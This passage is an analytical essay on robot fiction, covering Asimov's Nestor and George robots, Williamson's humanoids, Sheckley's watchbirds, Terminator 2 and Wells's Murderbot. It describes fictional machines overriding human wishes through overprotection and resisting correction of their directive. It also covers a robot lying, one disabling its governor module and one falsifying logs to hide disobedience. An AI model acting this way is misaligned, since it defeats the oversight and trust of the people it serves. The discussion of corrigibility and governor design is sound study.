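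Calvin then orders the robot to come to her, and he approaches step by step, muttering that he must stay lost, that he is intelligent, and that she is weak. He puts a hand on her shoulder and forces her down, and Black kills him with a burst of real gamma rays. Calvin doubts that this was exactly an attack, because she thinks the remaining half of the First Law was still holding him back.

His last words partly support both explanations of his behaviour. He boasts, as Calvin would expect, but he also says that no one must find him, and a robot trying to carry out Black's order might attack the person who found him even if he resented nobody. The other modified Nestors are evidence against Calvin's theory, because Bogert finds them friendlier than normal, if a little too pleased with what they know.

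### Whose orders deserve obedience?

A robot that vanishes because a tired physicist swore at it shows why it would help if robots could tell a serious order from an outburst. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", U.S. Robots tries to develop robots that can. The company wants to sell robots on Earth. According to Wikipedia's *—That Thou art Mindful of Him*, they would meet all sorts of untrustworthy and irresponsible people there, but the Three Laws would require them to obey everyone and protect everyone equally.

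Clarke quotes the story's question of whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent, intelligent man who doesn't know what his order will lead to. The decent man is the hardest case, because a robot could learn to spot criminals and still do great damage by obeying him.

The director of research designs a new series, the Georges, to work on this. They are meant to obey every order at first and gradually learn to discriminate. He points out to one of them, George Ten, that the Laws refer to "human beings" but contain no definition of the term.

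When earlier robots had to choose whom to save, they saved the greater number, because weighing people's talent or usefulness to society would have taken so long that the robots would have frozen. The company now wants the Georges to weigh people to decide whom to obey.

The robots decide that they owe obedience to human beings who are "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to command them. They ignore a person's shape because it has nothing to do with fitness. George Ten then considers who meets the standard best and chooses his companion, another robot, whom he recognises as a human being "more fit than the others". TV Tropes describes the conclusion as inevitable once the robots can't judge by outward appearance.

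The robots' conclusion is less inevitable than it seems. Mind, character and knowledge are sensible grounds for choosing between two people's orders, and looks are a bad one, as discrimination over skin colour shows. But the robots took a test for choosing among human beings and used it to decide who is human. A small child is human despite being unfit to give most orders, and a robot does not become human by being fit to give them.

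A separate definition of human beings would have blocked this step. At one point, the robots in *Robots and Empire* define them as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, the Georges could still have preferred a doctor's order to a child's, but they could not have preferred each other's orders. The definition might not last, though, since Clarke also finds that advanced robots in Asimov's later fiction recognise each other as human for the purposes of the Laws.

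The Georges go on obeying human beings, as the Second Law demands, but have found some they consider better qualified. They are the weakest example of curiosity among these cases, because they study people on instructions rather than from any evident wish of their own.

### Would a better idea of harm have helped?

The three stories involve different words, but learning and compulsion combine in much the same way in each.

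| Robots | What they learn | What changes in the law | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | How people feel | "Harm" now includes hurt pride and disappointment | Tells people what they want to hear |
| The sixty-two ordinary Nestors | That a robot which dies on the way saves nobody | Staying put no longer counts as letting a person come to harm | Stay in their seats |
| The Georges | What makes someone fit to give orders | "Human being" now includes robots | Rank each other's orders above people's |

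Nestor 10 is not in the table because his makers changed his law before he learned anything, and he used what he learned afterwards to carry out an order.

Even if all this is true of Herbie, one could still argue that his problem is a crude idea of harm rather than obedience. He considers only immediate pain. Since he could read Ashe's mind, he presumably knew about the marriage when he told Calvin that Ashe loved her, and he could have worked out that she would hear of it. The truth would have hurt her less than the lie did. Bogert suffers as well. After Herbie assures him that his calculations contain no mistake, he stays at his desk until five in the morning and gets nowhere. On this view, Herbie needed to learn more about people, including that disappointment passes and that most people would rather hear bad news than be made fools of.

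That seems largely right for "Liar!" Herbie is not much more than a week old when Calvin destroys him, and he might have improved. But Bogert, one of the company's experts, shares his view that the law covers harm of any kind. The compulsion also makes a crude idea of kindness more dangerous than it would be in a person. A tactful colleague with the same idea might have seen Calvin's face and stopped pretending. Herbie reads the horror in her mind, and all he can say is that he had to do it.

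The explanation fits "Little Lost Robot" less well. A crude idea of harm does start the trouble, because the ordinary robots would not accept that brief exposure to weak gamma rays was safe. The company could have taught them to judge the risk, but it removed half of the First Law instead. Harm has little to do with Nestor 10's disappearance, though. He hides because Black told him to, and Bogert says nobody could cancel the order because nobody could speak to him with more force or authority. Knowing more about harm would not have helped him much. He needed to know that Black was only speaking out of anger, and to be free to act on that knowledge.

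The explanation does not fit the Georges at all. Their idea of harm plays no part in the result, and their idea of obedience is the most refined in the three stories. They reach the worst conclusion from a human point of view, even though they have thought harder than Herbie or the Nestors about who should command them.

Better teaching could probably repair any one of these words, but someone would first have to know which word needs it. Clarke takes "Little Lost Robot" as evidence that somebody has to audit robots for compliance with the laws. An auditor who checked that each robot had the correct First Law would catch Nestor 10 but pass Herbie, the sixty-two Nestors who sat and watched the weight fall, and both Georges.

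## What happens when the directive works perfectly?

An auditor would also pass every robot in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", this time correctly, because the humanoids have exactly the directive their inventor gave them. They never argue their way around it or break down. They carry it out on one planet after another, and the people they serve end up with nothing to do. The story first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), which had also published Asimov's robot stories, and Moskowitz reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*.

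### How the humanoids take over a town

Underhill sells androids in a town called Two Rivers. His androids are huge and clumsy, and he has to speak slowly, in the right pitch and rhythm, to make one stop clearing the table and set it again. One afternoon he finds a gleaming new building on a block that was vacant a week ago. A small, graceful black machine stands in the window under a sign that reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The humanoids call this their Prime Directive. (Williamson was the first to use that phrase in science fiction, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive*. *Star Trek* later used it for a rule against interfering with other cultures.)

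A humanoid in the shop greets Underhill by name, having read the business cards inside his card case. It tells him it is time to discuss closing his business.

The takeover involves no violence. The next day a humanoid asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service, and when he refuses, it says he really has no choice. One of his salesmen gets a humanoid and quits. A customer who bought an android the week before wants her money back. The bank, where the humanoids have deposited a large sum, stops lending to him. He spends the last of his cash on toys to sell, but the humanoids are giving toys away. When he returns to the bank, humanoids are sitting at the desks and start bankruptcy proceedings against him. The judges already have humanoid assistants, so the case takes only a few days.

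Meanwhile Underhill's wife, Aurora, has accepted a free trial of a humanoid. When Underhill finds it in their house and tells it to get out, it stays, because only Aurora can end the trial. She is delighted with it, since it cooks, cleans, does her hair and gives their daughter Gay her music lesson.

Then the family discovers how much the humanoids consider dangerous. After Underhill runs a red light, a humanoid helping the police tells him that driving is too risky for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. He can't turn on the taps in his new bathroom, because somebody might try to drown himself, or open the windows, because somebody might fall or jump. The humanoids take away his son's football and skates. They consider wooden building blocks too hard and offer plastic ones. Aurora loses her stove, her needles and the car, and then her novels, "because they dealt with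 unhappy people in dangerous situations". When they take her sweets too, saying that extra weight shortens life, she cries and asks Underhill whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. He says no, because one is standing at his elbow.

Only the shabby flat over the garage stays the same. Its tenant, a sick old man named Sledge, tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids and that they cannot come in unless he asks them. He is building a weapon to destroy the machine that controls them from the planet Wing IV, 109 light-years away. Underhill makes the missing parts in secret. When the two men switch the weapon on, the humanoids outside keep working. One of them breaks the lock and explains that they knew about the weapon all along and had a shield against it. They let Sledge finish because they could use his invention as a source of power.

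Sledge collapses and asks the humanoids for help. The next day he is in hospital, cheerful, with a bandage around his head. A humanoid tells Underhill that they have removed a brain tumour that had made Sledge imagine that he had invented them and that he disliked the Prime Directive. Sledge says that whoever designed them, they're pretty wonderful. On the drive home, a humanoid notices that Underhill is trembling and asks what is wrong. He tells it that he is perfectly happy and that it won't have to operate on him. His hands lie folded on his knees because there is nothing left for him to do.

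### Why guarding comes before obeying

Asimov's Three Laws are ranked, but the directive on the sign in the window doesn't rank its three duties, so the humanoids have to work out an order themselves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that they insist on putting the last clause first. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) finds the two sets of rules otherwise much the same. Williamson's directive omits self-preservation, but the humanoids protect themselves anyway, since a wrecked humanoid can't serve or guard anybody.

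The duty to guard outranks the duty to obey because of how each applies. The directive sets no lower limit on "harm", and almost everything a person does carries some risk, so the duty to guard is always in force. The duty to obey applies only when somebody gives an order. If the order would let a person do something even slightly risky, the two duties conflict, and the humanoids refuse because Sledge designed them to keep people safe from themselves. They obey only harmless orders, so Underhill can have dinner whenever he likes but can't have a doorknob.

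The humanoids obey quickly when nobody could get hurt. When Sledge is dying on the floor, Underhill tells one of them to fetch a doctor, but it refuses because it must neither help nor hinder Sledge unless he asks. It agrees when Underhill tells it to call the doctor for Underhill himself.

The ordinary Nestors in "Little Lost Robot" were overprotective too, but their owners could order new ones with half of the First Law removed. Nobody can do that with the humanoids, and they would be least likely to obey an order to stop guarding people, since it would expose everyone to every danger at once.

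A humanoid assures Underhill that it can't injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". This rule doesn't stop the humanoids from cutting into a healthy brain, evidently because they consider the operation a treatment for unhappiness, not an injury.

### One brain with many bodies

All the humanoids are parts of a single machine. Its brain, Central, is on Wing IV and sends power and memory to bodies on many worlds. Whatever one humanoid sees, all of them know, and they never forget it. They don't need to talk, so they build houses in silence. Asimov's robots can disagree with one another, but a humanoid in Underhill's kitchen has no mind of its own, so it can't grow fond of the family and bend a rule for them.

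Central collects every fact that could improve its service. It knows people's names, how to arrange Aurora's hair and how much a few extra pounds shorten a life, but it doesn't try to find out what anyone wants on the whole. Aurora liked cooking a few special dishes for her family and might well have accepted a burnt finger now and then to keep doing it, but no humanoid asks her.

One of the humanoids asks Underhill why he helped Sledge. He replies that the humanoids are choking the life out of mankind. It says that others have protested too, "but only at first". It then tells him that he can't distinguish good from evil, and that he proved this by trying to break the Prime Directive. On this reasoning, anybody who objects to the directive is unfit to judge it, so the humanoids can hear any objection without learning from it.

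The humanoids' other question, whether Underhill is happy, is no more useful. If he said no, they would operate on him and he would soon say yes, so he says yes straight away to avoid the operation. Central therefore gets the same answer from people who like the humanoids, people who are terrified of them and people whose memories it has removed.

### A lock that kept its maker out

Sledge had good reasons for making the directive permanent. Sixty years earlier, as a young teacher of atomic theory on Wing IV, he published a few pages of mathematics that seemed harmless but turned out to describe a weapon. A war fought with it ruined the planet in less than a year. He spent that war underground, designing machines to fight in it. Afterwards he wanted to build machines that would clear the rubble and that nobody could ever use for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers wanted machines without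 that restriction to loot other planets, so he had to go into hiding to finish his work.

Ranking obedience first would have been dangerous because the humanoids would have fought for anyone who ordered them to. Sledge based Central's design on the directive and had Central defend it against human tampering. He exempted only himself. The humanoids were not to touch him, come near him or interfere with his freedom unless he asked.

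Sledge then lived contentedly beside Central and worked out how to introduce the humanoids to new planets with as little opposition as possible. He assumed that nearly everybody was grateful. The first person to tell him otherwise was a stranger who crossed mountains and burning lava to shoot him and "set men free". The shot missed, and the humanoids hurried the man to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was grinning in bed and saying that he liked the humanoids.

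They mentioned only then that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to become happy. Sledge had probably heard no complaints because these treatments had stopped people from complaining.

Sledge toured the planet and found what he calls "utter futility". People sat idle because the humanoids did everything better, and the directive ruled out suicide and most active sports. He went back to change it so that people could risk their lives if they pleased "and take the consequences". The humanoids followed him into the tower and overpowered him. They said his wish to alter the directive made him as dangerous as anyone else, and that the directive overrode his immunity. They also took the stranger's attack as proof that Central needed more protection, and moved everyone off the planet. By the time Sledge reaches Two Rivers, nobody may come within three light-years of that planet.

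To Central, a general who wants an army and an inventor who wants to repair his own mistake are doing the same thing, because both are trying to reach the relays that hold the directive. Sledge had protected the relays against people like the general and was surprised when the protection stopped him too. He had deliberately left out what AI researchers call corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

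His fear of misuse was understandable after what he had seen. His mistake was to choose the directive when, by his own account, guilt had driven him almost insane and he no longer believed in human goodness, and to make it permanent before anybody had lived under it.

### An end to research

The humanoids feel no curiosity, and they also put an end to people's. According to Sledge, they forbid science because a laboratory can produce something dangerous, and they make scholarship pointless because they can answer any question. People who see no point in learning give it up without being forbidden to. Gay, who had hoped to be a great musician, gives up the violin this way. She has improved a great deal with the humanoids' lessons, but she knows she will never play as well as they do.

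The ban on science makes the directive even harder to correct, because a person would have to understand Central to repair it. In exile, Sledge published his discoveries on several planets so that people there could defend themselves. But the discoveries were dangerous, so under the directive anyone who studied them needed the most protection, and the humanoids always came before people could mount a defense.

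Central itself keeps learning. It copies the screen that hid the stranger from its guards, gives its bodies sharper senses than Sledge had designed and gets better at brain surgery. By the end it has learned to lie, as the story about the tumour shows. Sledge had counted on the humanoids being able to apply what they knew but not to create anything, so he thought they would not recognise his new weapon. But they could watch him create it and take the result.

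This success may hurt the robots. They want to serve people forever on every world, but they were running short of heavy metals for fuel until Sledge solved the problem. They then removed the knowledge from his brain. If Sledge was right that they cannot invent, and nobody else is allowed to do research, they may have no one to solve the next problem.

### Happy endings

According to Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, Williamson's sequel ran in the same magazine in 1948 and came out as a novel, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. It is set about ninety years later. A physicist named Clay Forester is working on a secret weapon when the humanoids reach his planet, close his laboratory and drug his wife, who has complained of boredom. He joins rebels with psychic powers, which the humanoids lack, and they try to reach Central and change the Prime Directive, but fail. The humanoids treat Forester too, and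 when he wakes thirty years later, he no longer sees any reason to resist them.

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson says the psychic powers were the idea of Campbell, the magazine's editor, who had become interested in experiments on the subject at Duke University. Williamson doubted that people could defeat a perfect machine by any means, so he planned for the humanoids to master the psychic powers and brainwash everybody. He intended the reader to see this tragedy through the eyes of people who believed they were happy.

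Readers disagreed about whether the ending was tragic. Williamson recalls reviews in about fifty newspapers, no two of which understood it in the same way. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing a 1996 reissue, finds that *The Humanoids* "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters" than the original story. Stoddard thinks that the approval of the humanoids could be sincere or grimly ironic, like the last page of George Orwell's *1984*. Williamson called the ending "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", and in 1980 he published another novel, *The Humanoid Touch*, to try an alternative.

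Williamson's stated intention favours the grim reading, in which the humanoids have altered Forester's mind, but the disagreement is understandable. Forester would praise the humanoids whether they had really helped him or had cut out his objections. The earlier story, "With Folded Hands", avoids this problem because Underhill has not had the operation and can compare the cheerful Sledge in the hospital with the bitter man he knew.

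### Where the story came from

Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote "With Folded Hands" just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder whether well-meant inventions might end in disaster. He had an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive cold, heat and radiation that would have killed the man. Rereading it, he was struck by how inferior people were to machines in many ways, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

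Much later he noticed another source. He spent his first three years on a ranch high in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers. The floor was mud, so she kept him in a crib for longer than he could stand. He understood why, and he couldn't hate people he loved, but he thought the crib had left him with a lasting distrust of "benevolent protection". He had been through psychoanalysis by then and tended to look for explanations of this kind, and nobody remembers much from the age of three. Still, the crib explains why the humanoids are so gentle, which the bomb does not.

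Some readers treat the story as an answer to Asimov. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard says that Williamson looked at Asimov's idea of the robot from a different angle. In *Perfect Servants*, he also gives the story a political meaning, since the humanoids end up owning all the businesses, much as the state would under socialism. He contrasts this with Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", in which computers that obey the Three Laws guide the world economy and quietly arrange small losses for the executives who oppose them. Asimov presents this arrangement as good for humanity.

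Williamson didn't mention Asimov when McCaffery asked about the story's origins, so he may not have intended it as a reply to Asimov, even though readers have seen it as one. He agreed with McCaffery that the humanoids could represent any protection that becomes a restraint, including a government's.

### Machines that keep redefining murder

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" start with a definition of "harm" broad enough to include sweets, so its meaning hardly changes during the story. In Robert Sheckley's short story "Watchbird" (1953), the machines start with a much narrower definition and widen it themselves.

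Watchbirds are flying machines that prevent murder by detecting the signs that a person is about to kill and stunning him. Some murderers don't show the usual signs, so the engineers have built the watchbirds to learn from experience and share what they learn with one another. At first the murder rate falls. Then the watchbirds begin to protect animals, and people can't slaughter cattle. They stop a surgeon about to cut into a patient. They decide that machines are alive, so a driver may not switch off his engine, and they extend their protection to plants, which makes farming impossible. In desperation the manufacturers build a second flying machine, the hawk, to destroy the watchbirds. The hawks can also learn, and the story ends by suggesting that they will find other things to kill.

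Each step is easy to take, because killing a steer resembles killing a man and a surgeon's first cut looks a good deal like an attack. A watchbird searching for murders it has missed will look for things that resemble the murders it knows. It has no way to ask why people wanted to prevent murder. Anyone who knew the reason could see that the surgeon is trying to keep his patient alive.

The watchbirds and the humanoids learn to apply their directives well, but they can't learn whether the directives are right. A watchbird counts each new kind of killing it prevents as progress, and a humanoid does the same with each contented patient. Because they judge what they learn by the directive, nothing they learn can count against it. The people around them see the problem almost at once, but their distress is irrelevant to the watchbirds, and the humanoids treat it as a symptom to remove.

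More learning of the first kind makes matters worse. A watchbird that could not learn would have missed some murderers but left the farmers alone.

### Rewriting the directive

Perhaps Sledge just worded the directive badly. The blog Adventures Fantastic makes a version of this objection, saying that the humanoids consider only physical harm and overlook the psychological harm of too much protection. If the wording is the problem, a few more words should fix it, and Sledge's decision to make the directive permanent would matter much less.

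If the directive had said "guard men from harm to body and mind", very little would have changed in Two Rivers, because the humanoids already care about people's minds. Sledge built Central to ensure safety and happiness, and the humanoids say they serve both. When Aurora cries over her sweets, they could return the sweets or operate. Either would improve her mood, but the sweets would slightly shorten her life, while the operation would do her no harm that they measure. The new wording would give them an even stronger reason to operate, and to do it sooner.

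The wording Sledge wanted when he returned to the tower would be better. It might say "guard men from harm, but leave them free to take their own risks". Aurora would get back her stove and her novels, and her son would get back his football. The humanoids could still stop Underhill from driving through a red light, since he was endangering other people, but they would need consent for surgery.

It wouldn't save Underhill's business, though, because his customers were free to prefer humanoids. It also wouldn't bring Gay back to the violin, which she chose to give up. Central would still decide what counted as a free choice. Aurora accepted the trial after seeing what the machine could do for her but without knowing where it would lead, and a humanoid might call that consent to everything that followed.

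The effect of the new clause would also depend on whether it ranked above or below safety. Sledge's immunity was a clause of this kind, written for one man. The humanoids respected his freedom for years but ignored it as soon as he used it to reach for the relays, because the Prime Directive ranked higher. A clause protecting everybody's freedom would fail in the same way if it ranked below safety. If it ranked above, people would be free to change Central, including the directive itself. The wording that would have saved Two Rivers would therefore let people rewrite it, and that would bring back the generals Sledge wanted to keep out.

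He could have looked for a compromise, such as a lock that opened only when many people agreed, or one that closed for good only after a long trial on a single island. Either would have required him to listen to the people who lived with the humanoids. Instead, the directive was already locked when he learned what was wrong with his wording, by flying around a planet where people already lived under it.

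## What do robots learn once the control is lifted?

Sledge locked his directive where nobody could reach it. In three later works, somebody can remove the control or leave it out, so the author can show the same kind of machine with and without it. In James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the control is a switch that keeps a machine from learning. In Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017), it is a device that hurts a machine for disobeying. In Roger MacBride Allen's novel *Caliban* (1993), it is the Three Laws, which a designer leaves out of one robot.

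### A switch in the Terminator's head

In *Terminator 2*, a military computer called Skynet is at war with humanity in 2029. It sends a liquid-metal robot, the T-1000, back in time to kill John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance, while he is still a boy. The adult John sends back an older model, the T-800, which he has reprogrammed to protect and obey his younger self.

John tests the machine's obedience by telling it to stand on one foot, and it does. After it nearly shoots a bystander, he tells it that it can't go around killing people. It asks why, and in the dialogue reproduced on Movie Mistakes, he can only answer, "Because you just can't, OK? Trust me on this." The machine obeys anyway, and when a guard later gets in its way, it shoots him in the legs. It also asks what is wrong with John's eyes when he cries.

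Halfway through the film, the T-800 is hiding in an abandoned petrol station with John and his mother, Sarah, who ask whether it can learn. In the cinema version, it replies, "The more contact I have with humans, the more I learn." According to ScreenCrush's *The Most Important Scene in Terminator History Is a Deleted One*, Cameron dubbed in that line to cover a cut of about four minutes.

In the longer scene in the film's Special Edition, the T-800 explains that terminators can learn only if somebody switches the chip in their heads from read-only to write access. It tells the Connors how to open its skull and take out the chip. Sarah wants to destroy the chip because a terminator killed the man she loved and tried to kill her. John talks her out of it, and they switch the chip to write access.

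The film's adviser on neural networks, writing on Shinyverse, supposed that Skynet built the switch because it feared its own soldiers. If they learned too much, they might start to care about surviving and turn on Skynet, as Skynet had turned on people. But Skynet couldn't leave learning out, he reasoned, because the chips might need teaching before they were any use, and a terminator might later need to learn more to cope with an unfamiliar place. He explained the choice of a physical switch by pointing out that a computer virus can't flip it.

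He admitted that nobody could say exactly what the switch blocks. Even in read-only mode, the T-800 has to take in new facts to find John and plan an escape, so the switch must block only some kinds of memory. The switch doesn't affect obedience, since the T-800 still has its directive to protect John and still takes his orders after the operation.

### Does the cut change why it learns?

Cameron says he cut the scene for time, since the film ran about two hours and forty minutes and he wanted it twenty minutes shorter. ScreenCrush argues that the cut also changed the film's meaning. In the long version, people have to reach into the machine's brain before it can improve, so it is "just faking it better", whereas in the cinema version it comes to understand goodness by itself.

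This contrast seems overdrawn, because somebody who learns to read after an eye operation has still learned to read. The machine in the cinema version doesn't learn by itself either, since John teaches it slang, forbids it to kill and does most of the talking. (In another restored scene, listed by IMDb, he tries to teach it to smile.) ScreenCrush counts the joke "I need a vacation" as a sign of growth, but the line came about by accident. William Wisher, who wrote the film with Cameron, told Carr (2017) that the script only described the machine as looking as if it needed a vacation. Cameron liked how the phrase sounded and had Arnold Schwarzenegger say it.

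The two versions differ in what they imply about the killer in the first film, which was also a T-800. In the cinema version, terminators learn whenever they spend time with people, so the first killer could have learned too, but its time among people didn't make it any better. That leaves only the machines' purposes and the people they meet to explain why the two turned out differently. In the long version, the first killer may have been stuck in read-only mode, and viewers can imagine that it would have changed if somebody had flipped the switch.

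### An order the machine ignores

At the end of the film, after the T-1000 has melted in a vat of molten steel, the T-800 explains that its own chip must be destroyed too, because somebody could use it to build Skynet. John orders it three times not to go. It tells him that it now knows why people cry, though it can never cry itself. Since it can't destroy itself, Sarah lowers it into the steel.

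In *Terminator 2*, an exchange of emails about this ending, Belinkie, Fenzel and Lee (2015) disagree over whether the machine has stopped obeying. Lee thinks it has. In his reading, it has learned to interpret its directive broadly and sees that preventing Skynet from existing is the best way to protect John. Fenzel notes that John hugs the machine after giving the order and that the hug might count as withdrawing it, though he concedes that this is a weak basis for controlling an android. Stokes, who joins the exchange, proposes a loophole in which the machine doesn't go anywhere and only hangs over the vat while somebody else works the crane.

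An earlier scene supports Lee. The machine warns John against rescuing Sarah from a psychiatric hospital, because the T-1000 will probably be waiting there. John orders it to help, and it does. It follows his order over its own judgment of how to keep him safe, which it no longer does by the end of the film. But the stakes have also risen, from the danger of one evening to nuclear war. If orders and the directive compete like the potentials in "Runaround", a machine that had learned nothing might obey in the first case and refuse in the second.

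The script is little help because, in the version that ST News' *Terminator II* prints, John begs the machine to stay but never orders it to, and it steps off the edge by itself. The film adds an order, which the machine ignores, and a rule against self-destruction, which it follows. Belinkie suspects that Cameron wanted the slow descent because it was more dramatic. If so, the scene wasn't designed to test the machine's obedience.

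On screen, the T-800 breaks one rule and keeps another within a couple of minutes. That looks less like free will than a change in what its directive covers, much as Herbie came to count hurt feelings as "harm". The T-800 has also learned that it can leave John in tears and still be acting for his good, which Herbie never learned about Calvin.

It is harder to say whether the machine has learned to value people in general. Sarah believes it has, and in her closing voice-over she hopes people can learn the same lesson. Fenzel thinks she is describing her own change of heart. In his view, the machine has grown attached to one boy and learned to express this in ways people recognise, but it still thinks in terms of a mission.

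### A device that punishes disobedience

The narrator of *All Systems Red* is a security unit, or SecUnit, made of machinery and cloned human tissue. It privately calls itself Murderbot. The company that owns it rents it out to guard survey teams and miners, and controls its SecUnits with a governor module, an internal device that punishes disobedience. *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (2023) quotes Murderbot comparing the pain to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out".

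Slocombe and Dennis (2021), in *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, collect what Wells's stories reveal about the module. A literary scholar and a computer scientist, they find that it watches for several kinds of behaviour:

- A SecUnit must speak respectfully to its clients, even when they are about to get themselves killed. A central computer, HubSystem, can log a rude remark and have the module punish it.
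- It must stay within a hundred metres of at least one client. Dead clients don't count, so it can't kill one and carry the body around.
- It must not hack other systems unless a person directs it to.
- It must not act on certain impulses from its human tissue, which Murderbot says the module is "supposed to squash".

In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), Murderbot estimates that the module used to control 93 percent of its behaviour.

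The module doesn't control what a unit thinks or wants. Slocombe and Dennis distinguish three stages of a machine's action, conceiving of it, desiring it and performing it, and they place the module at the third. Their best evidence is a scene in the second novella, *Artificial Condition* (2018), with a ComfortUnit, a sex robot that also has a module. The ComfortUnit wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, who knows this but keeps it anyway because she trusts the module to stop it. The module does prevent the murder, but it doesn't prevent the ComfortUnit from smuggling Murderbot a message that reads "Please help me", although the help might well involve Tlacey's death.

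A SecUnit is therefore less tightly bound than Herbie or Speedy. It can disobey if it is willing to suffer for it, which makes it more like Radius in *R.U.R.*, who trembles at the threat of the stamping mill. Wells also has two kinds of control that are closer to true compulsion. Her fully mechanical robots have no modules and follow their programming, and Slocombe and Dennis never find them breaking it. An enemy can also fit a SecUnit with a combat override module, which Murderbot fears far more than an order. The module turns the SecUnit into a "gun puppet", a phrase quoted in UNC Charlotte's *Plan for the Day*, a set of course notes on the novella.

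### Thirty-five thousand hours of television

Before the novella begins, Murderbot took part in a massacre at a mine. The company wiped as much of its memory as it could, installed a new governor module and put it back to work. Murderbot had once received the specifications of the company's systems in a download. Stuck in a storage cubicle with nothing to do, it worked out the module's codes and disabled it, so that it could never lose control of itself again.

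It then remarks that it could have become a mass murderer, but discovered the company's entertainment channels. Over the next 35,000 hours, about four years, it watches or listens to nearly that many hours of films, serials, plays and music while still doing its job. Brookfield Institute's *Surviving the Corporate Galaxy* describes it as mostly minding its own business.

Murderbot learns about people much as Herbie does, from popular fiction. Serials show it why people quarrel, lie and fall in love, and it uses them to make sense of its clients. It compares its last few contracts to being stuck in a serial about a many-sided love affair, "except I'd hated the whole cast". Serials suit it because the characters can't look back at it. It dislikes eye contact, prefers to hide its face behind its helmet, and would rather watch its clients through security cameras than sit with them. Murderbot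 can go back to its programme when it sees that somebody is unhappy, whereas the First Law made Herbie do something about it.

Murderbot is a doubtful case of a robot that longs to learn about people. It is curious about them, but it wants to be left alone at least as much as it wants to understand them, and it seems to watch serials mainly because it enjoys them. At the end of the novella, Dr. Mensah, the survey team's leader, buys it from the company and offers it a home. It likes her more than any other human, but it slips away on a cargo ship without saying goodbye because it doesn't want anyone else to decide what it wants.

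Yet Murderbot keeps saving people. In "Compulsory", a miner named Sekai falls into a shaft. HubSystem orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a safety robot is on its way, but that robot is two hundred metres above and will arrive too late to save her. Murderbot jumps in after her, though it can't explain why, then alters HubSystem's records to make it look as if the rescue had been ordered.

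The rescue is better evidence of Murderbot's character than its four quiet years. A SecUnit that has disabled its module must behave like an ordinary one or the company will find out, so even a vicious machine might have done its job and waited. Jumping into the shaft went against an order and risked exposure, and Murderbot gained nothing from it. Mensah reasons similarly in the television series based on the novella. According to Theme Ontology's summary of the episode, she goes on trusting Murderbot because of what it has done to protect the team, even after a suspicious colleague, Gurathin, discovers that it had disabled its module before they hired it.

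Murderbot believes it killed the miners, but is unsure whether it malfunctioned or disabled its module in order to kill them. In *Artificial Condition*, it tells this to the robot that runs a spaceship. The robot finds the reasoning poor and suggests first asking whether the massacre happened at all, then whether some outside influence caused it, and who benefited. Murderbot goes back to the mine and learns that a rival operation had sent in malware to delay a shipment. The malware spread further than planned, and everything that could move went berserk. Four ComfortUnits, acting without orders, died trying to stop it.

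Murderbot therefore committed its worst act, the killings it named itself after, while the company still controlled it and without choosing to.

### Governors for real machines

Computer scientists have also proposed governors, and Slocombe and Dennis compare several of these designs with Wells's module. A designer could apply the ethical rules before the machine makes a decision, so that it considers only permitted actions, or put them in a separate module that approves or rejects each proposed action. Wells's module is of the second kind, which is why Murderbot knows it is there and can still think after disabling it. Most of the real proposals are also of the second kind.

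Ronald Arkin designed one of the earliest governors for weapons that select their own targets. The targeting system suggests a target, and the governor vetoes it if attacking it would break the laws of war, for example because it is a religious building. If the target is acceptable, the governor chooses the weapon, targeting pattern and release position that will best destroy it with the least damage to anything else, and checks that the remaining damage is proportionate.

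Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a governor that simulates, before a robot moves, what would happen to a nearby person under each possible action. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot carries on with its task. Otherwise it must take the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Winfield's team offered this as a rough version of Asimov's First Law but stressed that it did not make the robot ethical in any formal sense. In a later design by Bremner and colleagues, the governor can also reject every option and make the robot search for better ones.

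If Murderbot had carried Winfield's governor when Sekai fell, the governor would have sent it down the shaft, because staying put would have left her to burn and jumping would probably have saved her. The company's module existed to keep Murderbot at its post. The two devices have much the same structure, but they would have given opposite commands because Winfield's is meant to protect the person in danger and the company's serves the company. A governor enforces the rules of whoever sets it, and Slocombe and Dennis make a related point about GrayCris, the villainous corporation in the stories, which uses constructs to commit murder.

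They also explain that engineers like the separate design because people can check a small module with plain rules, even if the rest of the machine may be too complicated to analyse. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that such a module gives an attacker a single target, and Murderbot needed only one set of codes to disable its own.

Slocombe and Dennis find it puzzling that the module, which was supposed to punish hacking, let Murderbot hack it. Perhaps it didn't recognise what Murderbot was doing, or perhaps it allowed the attempt because Murderbot meant no harm. Wells leaves this open, but a real designer would have to settle it. Wells's module also differs from Arkin's governor, which vetoes an action before it happens. The module sometimes punishes a unit afterwards, as it does for rudeness, which wouldn't stop a machine that needs to disobey only once.

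### A robot without laws

Murderbot was punished into following a company's rules before it got free, whereas the robot in Allen's *Caliban* starts with no rules. Asimov approved the novel's outline shortly before he died in 1992, according to the notes on the first edition in *Isaac Asimov's Caliban*. The story takes place in his universe, on a planet named Inferno, where people rely on robots for everything and have lost the will to save their failing environment. They have had to call in Settlers, people from a rival culture that bans robots, to help repair it.

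A roboticist there, Fredda Leving, has been building new kinds of robot, some with revised laws. Their First Law, like Nestor 10's, leaves out the duty to prevent harm. Their Second Law requires them to cooperate with people instead of obeying them. They may protect themselves even against orders, and a new Fourth Law lets them do whatever they like within the limits of the other three.

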